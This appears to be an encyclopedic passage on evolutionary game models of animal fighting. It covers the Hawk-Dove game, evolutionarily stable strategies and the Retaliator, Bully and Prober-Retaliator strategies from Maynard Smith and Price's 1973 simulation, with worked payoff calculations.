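# Retaliator and punisher strategies in evolutionary game models of aggression

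## Why animals hold back in fights: the Hawk-Dove game

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of biology that studies behaviour whose success depends on how other members of the population behave. Its first big subject was fighting. Two animals that want the same mate, territory or food can threaten each other, push, attack or leave, and which of these leads to the most offspring depends on what opponents usually do. In these models, a retaliator displays harmlessly unless its opponent attacks, and then fights back. A punisher harms an individual that has attacked or cheated, at some loss to itself. Biologists modelled the retaliator first, as a possible explanation for why so many fights do so little damage.

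In "The Logic of Animal Conflict", published in *Nature* in 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of many species hold back in fights, a behaviour they called "limited war". They reasoned that the winner of a fight between two males gains mates, rank or territory, and so passes on more of its genes than the loser. One would therefore expect natural selection to produce the most effective weapons possible and a readiness to use them. Yet male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash and push antler against antler, but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The Arabian oryx has long horns that point backwards, so two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to aim them at each other.

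Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the modern study of animal behaviour, had described an even odder case of restraint in a cichlid fish. Two males display side by side, then beat their tails, then grip each other by the mouth and pull. Sometimes one male moves on to the mouth-pulling a few seconds early and lunges with open jaws at a rival whose flank is still unprotected. According to Lorenz, it always stops before its teeth touch. A review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book in the London Review of Books retells the case and adds that Lorenz probably exaggerated how common such restraint is, though it certainly exists. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) similarly notes that animals do fight, sometimes seriously harming themselves. A good theory should therefore explain both the widespread tendency towards restraint and its many exceptions.

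### The good of the species

Until the 1960s, most biologists were not puzzled that animals hold back in fights. Julian Huxley argued in 1956 that animals rarely use dangerous weapons on their own kind because "it would militate against the survival of the species". Lorenz held the same view, and Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, thought it was probably the most common one.

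But restraint's benefit to the species does not stop cheats from spreading. In a population of snakes that only wrestle, a male who bites would win his fights, mate more often and leave more sons, some of whom would also bite. Each biter harms the species slightly, but wrestlers and biters share that harm, while only biters gain from biting. On this reasoning, restraint survives only if whole populations of biters die out faster than biting spreads within populations of wrestlers.

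Biologists call that process group selection, and it needs unusual conditions. According to a 2013 breeding study, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, the groups should be small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange migrants, and a group that fails should leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. The geneticist Ronald Fisher, quoted in *Ronald Fisher and group selection* (Asher, 2025), had a simpler objection. Individuals are far more numerous than closely related, competing species and die much sooner, so selection has far more opportunity to act among individuals. After George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), group selection was out of favour for most of the rest of the century.

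Opinion has softened since. Asher cites a poultry experiment in which the breeder picked out the most productive groups of hens, rather than the most productive hens, and annual egg production rose by 160% in six generations. Selection between groups can evidently be strong when somebody imposes the groups and chooses which ones breed. Wild deer do not live under that regime. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule group selection out either. They claimed only that it could not by itself account for such elaborate anatomy and behaviour in so many species, which meant that holding back also had to pay the individual animal that does it. (William Hamilton had suggested another route: a reckless fighter may injure its own relatives, who share its genes. That may well matter in some species, but the Hawk-Dove game leaves it out.)

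### Payoffs and stability

Working out whether restraint benefits an animal requires a common unit for the gains and losses from fighting. Games between people lack one, because nobody has a good way of putting money and death on the same numerical scale. Maynard Smith pointed out that animals don't present this problem, at least in principle, because a meal, a territory and a broken leg all change the number of offspring an animal can expect to leave, and the payoff is that change.

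In the Hawk-Dove game, V is the value of winning a contest and C is the cost of serious injury, both measured in reproductive success. When two birds dispute a territory with room for only one, the loser breeds somewhere else, probably somewhere worse, so V is the breeding success an owner can expect in the disputed territory minus what the loser can expect elsewhere. An animal that retreats unhurt scores 0, which means that its reproductive success is unchanged and it may still breed.

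A strategy is a rule for what to do in a contest. The animal need not understand the rule or calculate anything; it only has to inherit it. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know which rules would last, and defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly the whole population uses it. Write E(A, B) for the expected payoff to an animal that plays A against an opponent that plays B. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, either

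- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so the first line compares the payoffs against I, which matter most. If J does worse against I than I does against itself, J dwindles. The second line covers ties. Selection neither helps nor hinders a mutant that does exactly as well as the residents, so its numbers can rise by chance (neutral drift) until mutants start to meet each other. I is then safe only if it does better against J than J does against itself.

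A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in economic game theory, is a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe the ESS as a Nash equilibrium with the tie-breaking condition added. Neither condition depends on the welfare of the population. A game can also have more than one ESS, and the starting mix of strategies then determines where the population ends up.

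### Hawks and Doves

The simplest game of this kind has two strategies. A Hawk always escalates, using tactics that can seriously injure the opponent, until it is injured or the opponent retreats. A Dove, called Mouse in the 1973 paper, displays and retreats if the opponent attacks. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, dates the game to Maynard Smith and Parker's 1976 paper, *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. The game is often presented as the 1973 model, but Leimar and McNamara call this strictly speaking incorrect, because the game is a one-move simplification of the computer simulation in that paper.

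The table gives the payoff to the animal named on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks fight until one gets hurt. In the game, they are equally good fighters, so each is equally likely to gain V or lose C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and the Dove leaves unhurt. Two Doves display until one gives up, and each wins half the time.

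An all-Dove population cannot last, because a single Hawk earns V in every contest while the Doves around it earn V/2. In an all-Hawk population, Hawks earn (V − C)/2 and a lone Dove earns 0. If V exceeds C, the Hawks earn more and Hawk is an ESS, because the prize is worth the risk of injury. (If V equals C, both earn 0, but Hawk is still an ESS by the second condition, since a Hawk earns V against a Dove and another Dove would earn only V/2.) If C exceeds V, Hawks lose on average by fighting, and a Dove that runs away does better. Li Richter and Lehtonen (2023) explain in *Half a century of evolutionary games* that neither pure population is then stable, and evolution leads to a mixture.

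If p is the share of Hawks in the population, a Hawk's expected payoff from a contest is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The difference between them is (V − pC)/2, so Hawks do better when p is below V/C and Doves do better when p is above it. The two strategies do equally well at p = V/C.

The figure V/C can describe a population in which that fraction of animals are Hawks for life, or one in which every animal plays Hawk with that probability in each contest. On the second reading one can check the mixture against the formal definition. Call the mixed strategy I, with p = V/C, and let a mutant J play Hawk with some other probability q. Against I, Hawk and Dove earn the same, so J ties with I and only the second condition can decide. Against J, playing Hawk instead of Dove gains an animal (V − qC)/2, and I plays Hawk more often than J does by p − q. So

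E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (p − q)(V − qC)/2 = C(p − q)²/2,

where the last step uses V = pC. A square is positive unless q equals p, so no mutant gets in.

Suppose V = 2 and C = 4. From the table, a Hawk gets −1 against another Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 1 against another Dove. The stable population is half Hawks, so each animal meets a Hawk half the time, and both types average 0.5. No animal can do better by switching, even though every animal would average 1 in an all-Dove population. This is a problem for the good-of-the-species view, because the species would do best with only Doves, but natural selection cannot maintain such a population.

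The whole loss comes from injuries. One contestant always gets the resource, worth 2, so payoff is lost only when two Hawks fight, which happens in p² of contests, or one in four here. Injury lowers the loser's payoff by 4 in each of these fights. The average loss is therefore 1 per contest, which is the missing 0.5 per contestant.

Deadlier fights do less harm overall. If C doubles to 8 while V stays at 2, Hawks fall to a quarter of the population, only one contest in sixteen is a real fight, and the average payoff rises to 0.75. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) examined whether evolution minimises the cost of escalated fights and found that it does not, at least in their extension of the game. The chance of meeting a Hawk multiplied by the cost of losing to one always equals V, so more dangerous fights happen less often.

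*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) introduced replicator dynamics, which describe how the mix of strategies in a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker assumed that each animal plays one strategy for life and that its offspring inherit it, so a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For Hawks and Doves this gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2, or p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) in the example. The rate is positive below one half and negative above it, so a population with 1% Hawks and a population with 99% Hawks both move towards 50%, slowly at first because one of the types is so rare. With two strategies, the stable resting points of this equation are exactly the ESSs. Taylor and Jonker showed that with three or more, a population can settle at a mixture that is not an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund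 (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that strategies can also spread without genetic inheritance, through learning or copying.

The game explains some restraint, but with V = 2 and C = 4 it still predicts a serious fight in one of every four contests, which is a lot. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) give the general figure as (V/C)² and remark that escalated fights are much less common in nature. In the notes' second version, two Doves display for so long that they use up the whole value of the prize. With the same V and C, two thirds of the population are then Hawks and four contests in nine escalate. Fights become rarer if injury is more harmful relative to the prize. In the first version, only one contest in 400 would be a fight if C were twenty times V, but that ratio is hard to measure in the wild.

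The game also gives animals few options. A Hawk escalates against every opponent, and a Dove retreats if attacked. Neither can be peaceful toward a peaceful opponent but fight an aggressive one, so a Hawk that attacks a Dove takes the whole prize at no risk. Hawks risk injury only when they meet other Hawks, which is why half the population in the example has to be Hawks before attacking stops being the better choice. A mule deer buck fits neither description, because its antlers could do real harm but it pushes and shoves without doing any. The game leaves out animals that display first and escalate only if their opponent does, although Maynard Smith and Price had included such an animal in their 1973 simulation.

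## How retaliation makes attack unprofitable

Biologists had thought about retaliation before 1973. Maynard Smith credited the zoologist Valerius Geist, who had stressed its importance in the evolution of animal fighting in 1966. George Price came to the idea through deer antlers, which take a lot of resources to grow but are poor weapons against another stag because branching antlers also work as shields. Price sent *Nature* a paper about them in August 1968, according to *Birth of the first ESS*, and Maynard Smith refereed it. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, writes that *Nature* accepted the paper on condition that Price shorten it, but that for some reason he never resubmitted it.

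In the 1997 Web of Stories interview *Publishing a paper with George Price*, Maynard Smith recalled that Price had argued, without algebra, that harmless fighting is stable because an animal that attacks risks retaliation. Maynard Smith said he later tried his new definition of an ESS on this "problem of retaliation" and found that Price had been right. When they came to write a joint paper, Price wanted more mathematics. The game was too complicated to solve on paper, so Maynard Smith taught himself some programming and simulated it.

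### The 1973 simulation

In the simulation, two animals take turns. On each turn, an animal can make a conventional move, which is unlikely to injure its opponent, make a dangerous move, or retreat. For the snakes, wrestling is conventional and biting is dangerous. Every dangerous move has the same chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats. The contest ends when one animal retreats, and the other wins.

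Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- Hawk makes a dangerous move on every turn.
- Dove makes only conventional moves, and always gets away from a dangerous one before it can be injured. (The paper has "Mouse" because Price, who had become intensely religious, objected to using the word "dove" for this, as Frank reports.)
- Retaliator makes conventional moves as long as its opponent does, and answers a dangerous move with a dangerous move.
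- Bully opens with a dangerous move and keeps attacking an opponent that replies conventionally. If the opponent attacks, Bully switches to a conventional move, and at the second attack it retreats.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves mostly like Retaliator, but on 5% of its peaceful turns it makes an unprovoked dangerous move, or "probe". It presses on if the opponent does not fight back and returns to conventional moves if it does.

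Two peaceful animals don't display forever. Each gives up after a preset number of moves.

All the animals were equally good fighters. Each dangerous move had a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then lost 100 points. Otherwise, the move left a scratch, and the opponent lost 2 points. The winner of a contest scored 60, and a loser without a serious injury lost nothing by retreating. Any animal without a serious injury also earned points for saving time and energy, from 0 in a contest of maximum length to 20 in a very short one. In the notation of the Hawk-Dove game, V is 60 and C is 100.

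In one contest between two Prober-Retaliators, both made conventional moves until the first animal probed on its twelfth turn. The second animal struck back, and both returned to conventional moves. The first animal probed again on its twentieth turn, and the second retreated. A Prober-Retaliator in this program always fights back unless it is seriously injured, so the second probe must have caused a serious injury. The loser therefore scored −102, counting the scratch from the first probe, and the winner scored 58 plus whatever it earned for time saved.

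Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of the five strategies, including each strategy against itself. The table gives the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator | Against Bully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 |
| Dove | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
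| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 |

In a population almost entirely of Retaliators, nearly every opponent is a Retaliator, so the "Against Retaliator" column shows whether the strategy is stable. Retaliators earn 29.0 there. A mutant Hawk earns −18.1, a Bully 11.9 and a Prober-Retaliator 26.9, so all three leave fewer offspring than the Retaliators. A Dove also earns 29.0, because it and the Retaliators never attack each other. Maynard Smith and Price still called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better.

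The two main figures are easy to reconstruct. Two Retaliators never hurt each other and each wins about half the time, which gives each of them about half of 60. A Hawk that meets a Retaliator starts a fight that goes on until one of them suffers a serious injury. At a 0.10 chance per move, that takes ten dangerous moves on average. The Hawk is about equally likely to win 60 or lose 100, which averages −20. It collects four or five scratches, which cost it about 9 points, and gets roughly that much back for the time it saves when it wins. The total is therefore near −20. (Since the outcome of each fight is either very good or very bad, even an average over 2,000 of them is uncertain by about two points. The differences between −18.1, −18.9 and −19.5 mean very little.)

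In each of the other columns, some other strategy earns more than the column's own. Hawks and Bullies earn 80.0 against Doves, while Doves earn only 29.0. Against Bullies, a Hawk earns 74.6 and a Bully 41.5. Against Hawks, Doves do best, earning 19.5 by leaving quickly, and Retaliators do worst, at −22.3. So a Retaliator gains nothing by fighting a Hawk. A population of Retaliators resists Hawks because a Hawk also loses heavily, in contest after contest, while Retaliators rarely meet a Hawk.

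Prober-Retaliator comes close to being stable. In its own column it earns 21.9 and a Retaliator earns 23.1. Probing is a waste against opponents that fight back, and pays only if there are enough Doves around to exploit. Suppose that a fraction m of the population are Doves and the rest are Retaliators. A Retaliator earns 29.0 against either of them. A Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m), which is more than 29.0 once m passes about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price gave the same figure, and remarked that a real population always contains young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like Doves whatever their genes. They expected evolution to produce mostly Retaliators or mostly Prober-Retaliators, depending on how many such animals there were, with the other strategies surviving at low frequency through mutation. (They missed another possibility, a stable mixture of Hawks and Bullies,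 which Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975, as Maynard Smith and Parker acknowledge.)

### Hawk, Dove and Retaliator

In the simulation, Retaliators can keep Hawks out when V is 60 and C is 100. Returning to a game with single moves helps show whether this depends on those values. Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the usual version, which adds a row and a column for Retaliator to the Hawk-Dove table. A Retaliator fights like a Hawk when it meets a Hawk and displays like a Dove otherwise.

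| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V | (V − C)/2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 | V/2 |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 | V/2 | V/2 |

In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk earns (V − C)/2 per contest, while the Retaliators earn V/2 from each other. The Hawk earns C/2 less, however valuable the prize is, because attacking a Retaliator wins the prize half the time, just as displaying does, but also carries an even chance of injury. The simulation results agree quite well with this, since C/2 is 50 there and the gap between the Retaliators' payoff of 29.0 and the Hawk's payoff of −18.1 is 47.1.

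With V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk earns −1 from a Retaliator, while two Retaliators earn 1 each. *Extension to any number of strategies* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) also uses these values. The all-Retaliator population is then the only one of the three pure populations in which no animal could do better by switching. If the prize V rises to 10 and C stays at 4, everybody ends up a Hawk in the game with only Hawks and Doves, because V exceeds C. With Retaliators present, a Hawk earns 3 from a Retaliator, but Retaliators earn 5 from each other, so Hawks still decline.

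Retaliators can take over from Hawks. If h is the share of Hawks in a population that otherwise consists of Retaliators, a Hawk earns (V − C)/2 from everyone it meets. A Retaliator earns the same from Hawks but V/2 from other Retaliators, so on average it earns (1 − h)C/2 more than a Hawk. This advantage is positive for any h below 1. It is tiny when nearly everyone is a Hawk, because Retaliators rarely meet each other, but it grows as they spread. Doves could not take over from Hawks when V exceeds C.

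Retaliation therefore explains restraint much better than the danger of fighting alone. Hawks and Doves fight each other less only if the harm from injury is very large relative to the value of the prize, whereas an all-Retaliator population has no serious fights, even when the prize is worth more than the harm from an injury. But the prize's value, V, cancels only if attacking leaves the odds of winning at exactly one half and two Retaliators can divide their wins without losing much in the process, and neither condition is guaranteed.

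### Striking first

Suppose more generally that an animal attacking a Retaliator wins with probability w. Attacking then earns it wV − (1 − w)C on average, and it should attack if that is more than V/2. A stronger animal could have a w above one half, but Maynard Smith and Price made all their animals equally good fighters. The only other advantage is striking first, which a Hawk always does against a Retaliator because a Retaliator never strikes first.

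How much that is worth depends on how dangerous each move is. Let s be the chance that a dangerous move causes serious injury. The attacker wins with its first blow with probability s. Otherwise the opponent strikes back, and if the attacker survives that too, it is back where it started. So

w = s + (1 − s)²w, which gives w = 1/(2 − s).

With s = 0.10, the attacker wins 52.6% of fights, close to the 50% used in the single-move table. With s = 0.90, the attacker wins 91%, because most opponents never get to strike back.

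Putting this value of w into the comparison with V/2 shows that striking first pays when

sV > 2(1 − s)C.

At s = 0.10, attack is profitable only if the prize is worth more than eighteen injuries, so V can reasonably be treated as irrelevant. With V = 60 and C = 100, attack becomes profitable at s = 0.77, ignoring scratches and the reward for saving time. Including that reward lowers the threshold to about 0.62, because fights with such dangerous weapons end quickly, which favours the attacker.

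Maynard Smith and Price acknowledged this limit, writing that raising the chance of injury per move from 0.10 to 0.90 would favour "Pre-emptive Strike" policies and make Hawk an ESS. The first result follows from the inequality, but the second seems to need a further change. Two Hawks still average about −10 at s = 0.90, because every fight between them ends with one winner and one casualty regardless of the injury rate. A Dove that always escapes before the first blow can injure it would still earn nearly 20 among them, as it does in the table. Hawk becomes stable only if the first blow can also injure an animal that was about to run, which is plausible with such dangerous weapons.

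They thought that such species were probably rare, because animals with such dangerous weapons would also injure their own relatives.

### Recognising an attack and answering it

A Retaliator also has to detect when its opponent has attacked. This is easy in the simulation because every move is either conventional or dangerous. Maynard Smith and Price argued that real animals often make a similar distinction, since a simple rule is easier for genes to produce than a finely graded one. For example, a snake needs simpler instructions to never use its fangs on a rival than to use them only up to a certain force.

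What an animal treats as an attack depends on what it can do safely. Cattle have very dangerous horns and charge rather clumsily, so it is difficult for them to fight physically without doing harm. If they treat any contact as an attack, the model predicts that they will settle contests by threatening from a distance, and they do stamp, paw the ground and bellow a great deal. Cats fight physically despite their teeth and claws. Maynard Smith and Price guessed that cats have many levels of fighting and that a cat tests its opponent only by small steps, so a contest has to escalate repeatedly before it becomes really dangerous.

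Threats alone cannot deter attack in either case. In a population whose members threatened but never fought, a mutant that ignored threats would lose nothing and win every contest. So some animals must be ready to fight, even if they rarely have to.

The simulated Retaliators fought back every time, unless the attack had already seriously injured them. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) examines the Hawk-Dove-Retaliator game with animals that carry out their strategies imperfectly, and scales competence from 0 to 1. Hawk is an ESS when competence is below one third. Above that, Retaliators and Doves can persist if the population starts with enough Retaliators. The one-third threshold depends on the paper's choice of payoffs and errors, and there is no reason to expect it in real animals. But one would expect low competence to favor Hawks, since an attacker has less to fear from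 an animal that means to fight back but often fails to.

### Settling a contest peacefully

In 1974 Maynard Smith pointed out another assumption, that two animals can settle a contest satisfactorily when both use only harmless methods. He saw no great difficulty with this when deer lock antlers and push, because the larger, stronger or healthier animal wins and the structure of the antlers protects both from serious injury. He called such contests tournaments.

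If two animals display without touching each other, the one that carries on longer wins, and both lose the time they spend. Maynard Smith found that the stable behaviour in such a contest is to persist for a random length of time. The average payoff is then zero, because the two animals' combined losses from displaying equal, on average, the value of the prize.

If two Retaliators display until they have wasted the whole value of the prize, V, each earns 0 instead of V/2. A Hawk that attacks a Retaliator still earns (V − C)/2, where C is the cost of an injury. Retaliation would then prevent attack only when C exceeds V, the same limit as in the game of Hawks and Doves. More generally, if settling peacefully has a cost k for each animal, two Retaliators each earn V/2 − k, and attack fails only if k is less than C/2. The simulation meets that condition, because each animal loses only its 20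 points for saved time in the longest possible contest, and C/2 is 50.

The claim that retaliation protects even very valuable prizes holds for animals that can settle a contest with little loss, such as by a pushing match, but is doubtful for animals that can only outwait each other.

### What a loser still has

The payoff for retreating unhurt is 0. Maynard Smith and Price chose this value, along with 60 for winning and −100 for serious injury, to represent a species whose males get more than one opportunity to mate. A male that retreats unhurt may win a later contest, but a seriously injured male may never compete again.

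They also considered a species in which each male fights only once in his life and all his reproduction depends on the result. Retreat is then as bad as injury, so both score −100. A Hawk's average against Retaliators stays at −18.1, because a Hawk that loses such a fight always does so through injury. But when two Retaliators meet, the one that loses peacefully now scores 100 points less. Each loses half the time, so their average drops by 50, from 29.0 to −21.0, slightly below the Hawk's. A Dove among Hawks drops from 19.5 to −80.5, far below the Hawks' own −19.5. Hawk becomes the best strategy, as the paper states, because avoiding a fight no longer brings any benefit, even though Retaliators fight back just as hard.

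For long-lived animals with many chances to mate, by contrast, Maynard Smith and Price suggested payoffs of 60, 0 and −500. A Hawk would then average less than −200 against a Retaliator.

"The Logic of Animal Conflict" attributes the success of restraint to two factors. Retaliation lowers the reproductive success of Hawks, and the prospect of mating later reduces what an animal loses by retreating unhurt. Restraint would be harder to sustain if either factor were missing.

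### Contests without memory

In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, retaliation reduces aggression over generations because Hawks leave fewer offspring, not because individual Hawks learn to leave Retaliators alone. Each animal responds only to what has happened so far in the current contest and remembers no earlier contest, whether with the same opponent or another. A Hawk that has lost to a Retaliator therefore attacks the next one in exactly the same way.

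People often say that retaliation requires repeated interaction, which can mean three things. First, a single contest can consist of many moves, as in the simulation, so a Retaliator can answer an attack before the contest ends. Second, an animal can have later contests with any member of the population. The simulation includes these only through the payoffs, where they explain why serious injury lowers an animal's payoff so much more than retreating unhurt does. Third, the same two animals can meet repeatedly and remember what happened, like hens in a small flock. The 1973 model doesn't include this, and a year later Maynard Smith listed previous experience with the same opponent among the most important complications he had left out.

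Each of these can occur without the others. Two stags that meet only once can still trade many blows, and both may have years of breeding ahead. On the 1973 reasoning, restraint can be stable between them even though neither will ever recognise the other. Two neighbours might meet every day but have weapons so deadly that the first blow decides the fight. The victim of a surprise attack would then have no chance to strike back, however long the two had known each other.

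*Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) describes a model in which the same two animals play a series of Hawk-Dove games and one of them is more likely to win any fight. In the 1973 simulation, a Retaliator that meets a Hawk averages −22.3 by fighting back and would have averaged 19.5 by running away as a Dove does. It never recovers the difference because neither animal has any memory. In repeated meetings, the Retaliator might recover it if the Hawk could remember the earlier fight.

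## How a population of retaliators can break down

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, although a Dove does just as well against it. Retaliator meets the loose definition near the start of their paper, but not the exact one two pages later. To meet the exact definition, a Retaliator would have to earn more against a Dove than a Dove earns against another Dove, but both payoffs are 29.0. They are equal because the two strategies differ only in how they respond to an attack, and neither attacks first.

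Natural selection therefore favors neither Doves nor Retaliators, and the share of Doves rises and falls by neutral drift. In a population of N animals, the descendants of one mutant Dove have a one-in-N chance of eventually replacing all the Retaliators. The animals would keep displaying without injuring each other, so the change would make no difference until a mutant attacked.

### How many Doves are too many

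Let r be the share of Retaliators in a population that otherwise consists of Doves. Every animal displays and earns V/2. A rare Hawk takes the whole prize from each Dove and has to fight each Retaliator, so it earns

(1 − r)V + r(V − C)/2.

This is less than V/2 if r is greater than V/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 4, r must be greater than one third, so a population can be almost two thirds Doves and still keep Hawks out. The Doves are protected even though they never fight back. If the prize is worth 10 and C is still 4, Retaliators have to make up more than about 71% of the population. The value of the prize matters only when there are Doves, because Hawks can take it from them without a fight.

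The 1973 simulation had three kinds of attacker, and each needs a different share of Doves in the population to do better than the residents. If that share is m, an attacker does better when its average payoff against this mixture exceeds 29.0.

| Attacker | Payoff against Dove | Payoff against Retaliator | Gains when Doves exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | 26.9 | 7% |
| Bully | 80.0 | 11.9 | 25% |
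| Hawk | 80.0 | −18.1 | 48% |

The order depends mostly on what an attacker loses when it picks the wrong opponent. A Prober-Retaliator stops when its opponent fights back, a Bully soon runs away, and a Hawk fights until somebody is injured. (For V = 60 and C = 100, the formula above would let Hawks in only when Doves exceeded 62%. They get in sooner in the simulation because a quick win over a Dove also saves time.)

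Invasions by Prober-Retaliators and by Bullies both end with fewer Doves than they started with. Against a Prober-Retaliator, a Dove averages 17.2 and a Retaliator 23.1, so Doves lose ground to Retaliators as Prober-Retaliators spread. Eventually there are too few Doves to make probing worthwhile, and the Prober-Retaliators decline too. Bullies have the same effect more strongly, since a Dove earns 19.5 against a Bully and a Retaliator earns 57.1.

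The spread of Hawks instead increases the ratio of Doves to Retaliators, because a Dove earns 19.5 against a Hawk by leaving at once, while a Retaliator earns −22.3. This makes attacking even more profitable. In a population where Prober-Retaliators and Bullies regularly appear by mutation, these more cautious attackers usually remove the surplus Doves long before Doves reach 48%. Such a population is therefore fairly safe from Hawks, but if Hawks are the only attackers that mutation produces, nothing removes the surplus Doves.

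This assumes that Doves behave as they do because of their genes. Some animals behave like Doves because they are young, old or sick, and selection cannot remove them. If these animals exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators take over and stay. Once established, Prober-Retaliators can persist until such animals fall to about 4%, although that figure rests on a payoff difference of only 1.2 points, which is within the simulation's sampling error.

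### Rare Hawks and the loss of Retaliators

In the single-move game, if Hawks are a share h of the population, a Retaliator's average payoff minus a Dove's is h(V − C)/2. When an injury lowers fitness by more than the prize raises it (C > V), this difference is negative for any h above zero. Each Hawk that appears therefore shifts the population slightly from Retaliators towards Doves, even while Hawks are dying out.

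The effect is small at first. With V = 2 and C = 4, if Hawks suddenly make up 1% of a population that is otherwise almost entirely Retaliators, the ratio of Doves to Retaliators rises by about half a percent by the time the Hawks die out. In a population with only 40% Retaliators, the same number of Hawks takes much longer to die out and raises the ratio by more than 5%. With repeated mutation, the share of Retaliators should therefore fall faster and faster towards one third, below which Hawks can invade.

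The population then moves to the mixture of half Hawks and half Doves, and Retaliators cannot reinvade. A rare Retaliator in this mixture does as well as a Dove against Doves, but it loses an average of 1 against Hawks, while a Dove loses nothing. It therefore averages 0, while the Hawks and Doves average 0.5. The same argument works for any V below C.

Retaliators could take over a population made up only of Hawks, but Doves prevent this by doing better against the Hawks. When V is below C, Retaliators never outperform Doves while any Hawks are present, so they persist only if the Hawks die out before Doves have replaced the Retaliators. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* describes both outcomes for V = 2 and C = 4. A population with few Retaliators goes to the Hawk-Dove mixture, while one with enough of them loses its Hawks and keeps some combination of Doves and Retaliators. Predicting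 how violent a species will be therefore requires knowing its initial mix of strategies as well as the payoffs.

If V exceeds C, fighting a Hawk is worth more than running away, so Retaliators do better than Doves when a few Hawks are present. Drift can still make Doves common enough for Hawks to invade, but the Hawks then eliminate the Doves and the Retaliators eliminate the Hawks, which restores restrained fighting.

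### Hawks and Bullies

The stable mixture of Hawks and Bullies that Gale and Eaves pointed out contains no Retaliators at all. Its composition follows from the 1973 payoffs. If a share h of the population are Hawks and the rest are Bullies, the average payoffs are

- Hawk: −19.5h + 74.6(1 − h)
- Bully: 4.9h + 41.5(1 − h)

Hawks and Bullies have the same average payoff, 20.4, at h = 0.58, so the mixture has about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies. Bullies do better if Hawks become more common than this, because Bullies avoid long fights with them, and Hawks do better if Bullies become more common, because Bullies run away from Hawks.

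A rare Retaliator in this mixture averages 11.4 and a Prober-Retaliator 13.6, so neither can invade. A Dove averages 19.5, which is close enough to 20.4 that sampling error could explain the difference, so a few Doves might survive. Retaliators would need to make up about a fifth of the population before they did better than the average Hawk or Bully.

The animals in the mixture get an average payoff of 20.4, compared with 29.0 in a population of Retaliators. One contest in three is between two Hawks and ends in serious injury. The mixture still persists, as a mixture of Hawks and Doves does, because no animal gains by switching strategies.

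A population of Retaliators could reach this state through drift. Once Doves pass 48%, Hawks invade, and the population moves towards a mixture of Hawks and Doves in which each averages 23.6. A Bully in that mixture earns 37.4, because it takes the prize from Doves and runs from Hawks, so Bullies replace the Doves. This route is likely only if Bullies and Prober-Retaliators are absent while Doves accumulate.

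Maynard Smith and Parker thought that the outcome would depend on the behaviour of a species' ancestors, and did not find this surprising. They pointed out that ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos all move fast across open plains but in quite different ways. The comparison is slightly flawed, because all three animals move well, whereas every member of a mixed population of Hawks and Bullies does worse than it would in a population of Retaliators.

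### Two ties in the payoffs

*Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, by the mathematician Zeeman, summarises an analysis of a four-strategy version of the game, without Prober-Retaliator. Zeeman called a game stable if small enough changes to its payoffs leave the overall pattern of evolution the same. This game is not stable, and Retaliator is only a "weak attractor", meaning that a population that starts near all-Retaliator stays near it but does not necessarily return to it. When Zeeman adjusted the game to make it stable, Retaliator became a proper attractor, to which nearby populations do return. To Zeeman's surprise, the mixture of Hawks and Bullies also became an attractor. Zeeman thought this second attractor had implications for the evolution of pecking orders.

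Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) studied all five strategies in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*. They noted that nobody can measure the payoffs directly in experiments, so they assumed only that winning is better than losing, losing is better than wasting time, and injury is worst. This leaves three possibilities.

If the value of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury, selection turns any starting mixture of the five strategies into a population of Retaliators. Doves can then increase by drift until attackers invade, after which the population may cycle back to Retaliators.

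If the prize is worth less than an injury but more than the combined time that two displaying animals waste, Retaliator is again stable except for the drift towards Doves. Schuster and colleagues say that all the numerical examples in the earlier literature fall in this range.

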